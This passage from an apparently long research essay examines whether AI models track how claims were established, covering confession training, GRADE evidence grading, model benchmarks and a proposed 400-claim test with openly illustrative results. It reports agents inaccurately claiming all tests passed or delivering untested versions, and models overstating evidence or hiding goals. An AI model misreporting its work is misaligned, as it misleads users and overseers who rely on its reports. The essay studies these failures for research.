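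Alfaqeeh and colleagues also recommend having agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. That would prevent many copying errors, though an agent could still insert the wrong entry. Outside readers would need the files too. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released logs or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

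Coding agents could make their reports easier to check by stating which version they tested, under what conditions, what record supports the result and what remains unchecked. In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent would report that the plugin started with a stand-in client in 19 milliseconds, and add that nobody had yet tried it with the real program. This would separate the tested claim from the inferred one. It is not known whether such reports would change what developers accept.

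Telling agents to test more had little clear effect in *AgentSWE*. When the instructions asked for extra test cases and complete trial runs, average scores rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on building a document translator and from 29.6 to 31.2 on building a slide maker. Both changes were within the variation between runs. *AgentSWE* does not report whether the agents' final reports became more accurate.

### Rewarding a separate confession

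In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method that trains a model to write a "confession" after its main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the task. A model that skipped a test can therefore admit it without lowering its task score. The confessions seldom failed to reveal misbehaviour.

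To judge whether a model's confessions are useful, developers need to know how often it confesses to something it didn't do, as well as its false-negative rate. A model that confessed to skipping a test after every task would never miss a skipped test, but nobody could learn anything from its confessions.

Mason and Anand's second theorem implies that a reward based on the model's text alone cannot distinguish a true confession from an equally plausible false one, so the grader also needs to read the log. Confessions should work better for problems the model has noticed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could have confessed to delivering an untested version only if it had noticed that the file had changed since the last run.

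Some evidence suggests that training in honesty carries over to new situations. *Split Personality Training* cites a 2025 method called Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The models also became more willing to admit hidden goals that researchers had given them. But admitting a goal is different from remembering whether a test ran, so this result may not extend to agents' reports about their work.

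Confession training could make the model worse at its task because it changes the same weights that produce the main answer. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the model works. As a result, the training cannot harm the work or improve the original report. An agent could still falsely tell the user that all tests had passed, and the correction would appear only if someone switched on the honest reporter and asked.

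## Designing a test of whether models track evidential status

An agent's log shows which tests it ran, but most claims have no such log, so researchers have to establish a claim's evidential status themselves before they can test whether a model tracks it. If they followed every handbook's references for a melting point and found no measurement, they still wouldn't know whether nobody had measured it or somebody had but never published the result. They also need a rule for labelling claims that are both tested and endorsed. Medicine has detailed rules for judging the evidence behind a claim, so it is a good place to see how hard this labelling is.

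### How medicine grades evidence

Medical reviewers often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* defines "high" as being very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" as meaning that the true effect is probably substantially different. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence for its benefits and low-certainty evidence for its side effects.

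Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. As *Effects of music interventions on disorders of consciousness* explains, the rating drops one level for a serious concern and two for a very serious one in any of five areas. The areas are bias in the studies, disagreement between them, a poor match with the question, imprecise results, and signs that some results went unpublished. Evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low rating, as in *General HIV-Related Knowledge and Attitudes Among Nurses and Nursing Students*, but reviewers can raise it, for example if the effect is large.

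Suppose a single study finds that an examination detects 80% of painful trapped nerves in the neck. Under the rules in *Diagnostic accuracy of physical examination tests for painful cervical radiculopathy*, the GRADE rating starts at high, but reviewers treat a single study as both inconsistent and imprecise, so it falls to low. If the study also had a high risk of bias, the rating would fall to very low. The 80% figure would still be a tested claim, because GRADE rates how far testing has settled a question, not whether a claim was tested or only endorsed.

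*Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) cites a study of 1,567 treatments and other interventions in Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence. Only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for the main outcome. A model that presented every treatment as well proven would therefore usually be wrong about the evidence, even if many of the treatments worked.

The ratings also depend on human judgement. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices a reviewer has to make for the software, such as the smallest difference that matters to patients and the statistical model for combining studies. Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (Eachempati) describes several, including neglecting whether the studies had enough participants. A model that disagrees with a published rating is therefore not always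 wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the same model judgements agreed with Cochrane's 65.2% of the time and with another group of reviewers' 74.2% of the time, averaged over six parts of the assessment.

### How well models apply the grades

Models can apply GRADE fairly well when they have the studies and a set procedure. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents help write clinical guidelines and refer doubtful cases to experts. On 300 sets of evidence from British eye-care guidelines, the system's certainty ratings matched the published ones 86% of the time, compared with 69% for a single GPT-4.1 agent without experts. The single agent also lacked the cross-checks between agents, so the experts may not account for the whole difference. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025)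 reports 63.2% agreement on 115 Cochrane reviews for a program that applies an adapted version of GRADE.

A model can have the relevant studies and still judge them poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind systematic reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Unlike human experts, all the models lacked scepticism toward low-quality findings. Fine-tuning on medical knowledge made them less accurate.

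A model may word its answer too strongly even when it has the right certainty grade. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had four open-weight agents answer 65 questions based on recent Cochrane reviews by searching medical databases. The scoring rules called for a plain statement when certainty was high, "probably" or "likely" when it was moderate, "may" or "might" when it was low, and "very uncertain" when it was very low. When the agents could find the review itself, they averaged 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. Their most common fault, found in 19% to 33% of their attempts, was wording that did not match the certainty. The wording was too strong in 78% of those answers.

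When Gumus hid the review and limited the search to earlier publications, average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Much of the agents' success therefore seems to have come from finding a document that already gave the answer and its grade.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims without giving them any studies. The models chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A probe of the models' activations was right 47% of the time. But 49% of the test claims had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right more often than the typical probe. The probe's AUC of 0.72 is better evidence that the activations contain some information about the grades.

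The labels may also have made the models look worse than they are. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of individual trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded these claims by ranking the trials on an automatic score for risk of bias. A one-sentence finding gives little information about how well a trial was run, so a model could judge medical evidence sensibly and still fail to reproduce this ranking.

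### A test with 400 claims

Researchers could avoid uncertain labels by inventing both the claims and their evidence. The following design is an illustration with made-up results. As in the experiment proposed earlier for warnings, researchers invent several thousand chemical compounds and write documents about them. They create claims about melting points with each of the four statuses:

- For a tested claim, a laboratory log records that a chemist melted a sample and read the figure.
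- For an endorsed claim, several handbooks give the same figure, which they all copied from an estimate that nobody checked.
- For an inferred claim, a document works out the figure from related compounds.
- For a self-generated claim, no document gives a figure, so the researchers ask the model to guess and keep its answer.

The researchers wrote all the documents, so they know that none of the handbook figures comes from a measurement. They can put the documents in the model's context to test whether it can identify a claim's status from them. Or they can fine-tune the model on the documents and then test it without them, to find out whether its weights retain the status. In both versions, they give the model a plain sentence such as "Compound 212 melts at 122 °C" and ask it to choose one of the four labels.

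The researchers select 100 claims of each status from this pool. In each group, half the claims are true, and the model's confidence in them is spread over the same range. Without this matching, a model might label many claims correctly from its confidence alone. The pool has to be large because, if only one guess in ten is right, the researchers need about 500 guesses to find 50 true ones.

The table shows how a model might label the 400 claims.

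| True status | Called tested | Called endorsed | Called inferred | Called self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 95 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Endorsed | 70 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Inferred | 4 | 3 | 90 | 3 |
| Self-generated | 2 | 3 | 5 | 90 |

The model labels 300 of the 400 claims correctly (75%), three times what guessing would achieve. It is correct on 95% of tested claims, 90% of inferred claims and 90% of self-generated claims, but only 25% of endorsed claims. It labels 70 of the 100 endorsed claims as tested, so only 95 of the 171 claims it labels as tested (56%) were actually tested.

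Its "tested" label would be even less reliable in ordinary use if most claims were endorsed. Suppose 1,000 claims consist of 100 tested, 800 endorsed, 50 inferred and 50 self-generated ones. With the same error rates, the model would label 658 claims as tested, and only 95 of those labels (14%) would be right. Its overall accuracy would fall to about 39%. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table, so that readers can calculate how reliable the labels would be for their own mix of claims.

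### Changing only the status

A model may label a claim correctly and then ignore the label, much as several models recognised the more reliable observer but did not follow that observer's report. A second measure can detect this. Researchers keep the compound, the figure and the laboratory the same but change how the record accounts for the figure. In one version, the laboratory "read 122 °C on thermometer B", and in the other it "took 122 °C from the handbook". They then tell the model that thermometer B was faulty and ask whether the laboratory should measure the compound again. The effect of the status is

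effect = P(measure again | figure measured) − P(measure again | figure copied)

If the model requests a new measurement for 60 of 100 measured figures and 55 of 100 copied ones, the effect is 5 percentage points. A model that followed the record exactly would have an effect of 100 points.

The faulty thermometer gives the model a reason to treat the two figures differently. Asking which figure to trust would be a poor test if the researchers had made tested and endorsed claims equally accurate. In a companion version, the publisher withdraws the handbook because of errors, and the effect should reverse to −100 points. This version would expose a model that had only learned to request a new measurement whenever it saw the word "thermometer".

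### How the test could mislead

A claim's wording can reveal its grade. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, a classifier that used only word statistics predicted the grades better than the probes did, with an AUC of 0.79, and adding the models' activations made its predictions worse. Nearly all the claims graded very low came from the trial database, while those graded high came mostly from official recommendations and from a list of practices that later trials had overturned. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the source. Tayebi Arasteh wanted to compare nearly identical claims with different grades, but the collection contained almost no such claims.

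Even if all 400 claims in the test use the same sentence pattern, their numbers might differ with evidential status. Measured melting points might have decimals, for example, while guesses are round. The researchers should train a simple classifier to predict each claim's status from its text alone, and revise the claims until the classifier does no better than chance.

A model may also have memorised the grades of real claims, such as that the evidence for a treatment was of low certainty. Repeating a memorised grade would not help it judge a claim that nobody had graded. Gumus used reviews published after the announced training cut-offs of the major commercial models. But 18 of the questions had an earlier review with the same conclusion, so a model could already have read the answer. Another 11 had an earlier review with a different conclusion, and these are especially useful because a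 model that repeated the old answer would be wrong.

Multiple-choice labels can be scored without a judge, but testing whether models mention a claim's status unprompted requires scoring ordinary prose, often with another model. Gumus first tested the judge on empty answers and found that it penalised 14 of 30 for refusing to answer, which led to a clearer rule. Two judge models later agreed on 94% of decisions, but their disagreement about one penalty changed the ranking of the agents.

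Labels produced by models raise a similar problem. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored overstatement using eight language models' annotations of more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from machine-learning papers. A model might score well because it shares the annotators' tendencies. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro judged risk of bias with 83% accuracy, better than humans. But the study's reference answers combined judgements by GPT and by people, which may have favoured GPT.

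Tayebi Arasteh suggests that light fine-tuning might help models state the grades, but given how much the words alone revealed, it might only teach them which words go with "low". When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims from two grading systems and tested them on a third, the probes' AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. After any fine-tuning of this kind, researchers should test the model on new subjects and kinds of document. They should also change the record behind a claim and check whether the model's label changes with it.

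### Keeping status outside the weights

A model that had to look up how a claim was established each time would not need to remember it. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes an external store of *qualified claims*, each stored with its conditions, provenance and evidence. An ordinary database entry might record only that a certain protein has a sugar chain attached at position 62. The qualified claim adds the organism and tissue, the experimental method, the source database and its version, a category of evidence, and the claim's status, such as admitted, contested or retracted. If another database reports a different sugar chain at the same position, these details can show whether the two entries conflict or describe different tissues.

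Unlike the four statuses, Zappa's evidence categories separate claims by whether they were supplied by a database's curators, derived by computation, extracted from text by a model, or asserted by a person. The curated category would include both measured and copied melting points, so a reader could tell them apart only by the recorded method. Whoever fills in the store still has to decide what counts as a test. If language models fill it in, they might drop hedges, as the memory software did.

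Zappa calls a model that answers from such a store a *Large Knowledge Model*. It would output references to stored claims or operations, and software would turn these into readable text. Each statement would have to point to an admitted claim or a recorded computation, or be marked as only a proposal. Otherwise, the model would refuse to answer. Developers could correct an error by editing the claim, without retraining the model.

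This would prevent the model from presenting a made-up melting point as established fact, but the model could still choose the wrong entry, just as research agents attached real numbers to the wrong experiments.

Zappa sets five tests for such a system:

- *Check* a statement against stated rules and existing claims, and give a reason for the verdict.
- *Connect* its terms to things already in the store.
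- *Derive* consequences from it, recording the method and the premises.
- *Act* on it by running the computations linked to its terms.
- *Delimit* what the store covers, and refuse questions that fall outside it.

The first of these does not count as testing a claim because, like a model's check of its own answer, it adds no new observation. The third comes closest to tracking evidential status because it requires the system to keep derived claims separate from the claims they depend on.

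The main drawback is the work of building and maintaining the store. Somebody has to decide which conditions matter in each field, and a poor choice would hide contradictions. Describing what the store covers might also require an impractical amount of detail. Zappa says that assisted extraction has made detailed claims much easier to write, but leaves open whether the benefits justify the total effort. Much of the system has yet to be built. *Kurate* (2026) describes a more limited system that keeps a structured quality record for each scientific paper, with judgements linked to specific passages, and applies it to 4,347 medical and pharmacological papers. Language models help make those judgements, so the records can contain the same errors as other automated labels.

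Zappa calls two questions about the Large Knowledge Model speculative. One is whether a model that can only output references would be fluent enough to be useful. The other, which Zappa considers the harder objection, is whether training on a feasible number of qualified claims could compete with training on vast amounts of ordinary text.

Zappa also argues that no system can pass all five tests if it holds knowledge only in its weights. The opposing view is that large enough models could learn these abilities, while the burden of maintaining a separate store would grow faster than its benefits. Zappa accepts that the argument would fail if a system without a store reliably passed all five tests at scale, including refusing questions beyond its knowledge.

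Zappa suggests testing whether the store helps by comparing a model that uses it with the same model given the same content as ordinary text. The 400-claim test could be part of that comparison, with the laboratory logs and handbooks either entered in the store or supplied as documents. Zappa's planned first project would also replace the language model partway through to find out whether the system's expertise lies in the store or in the model.
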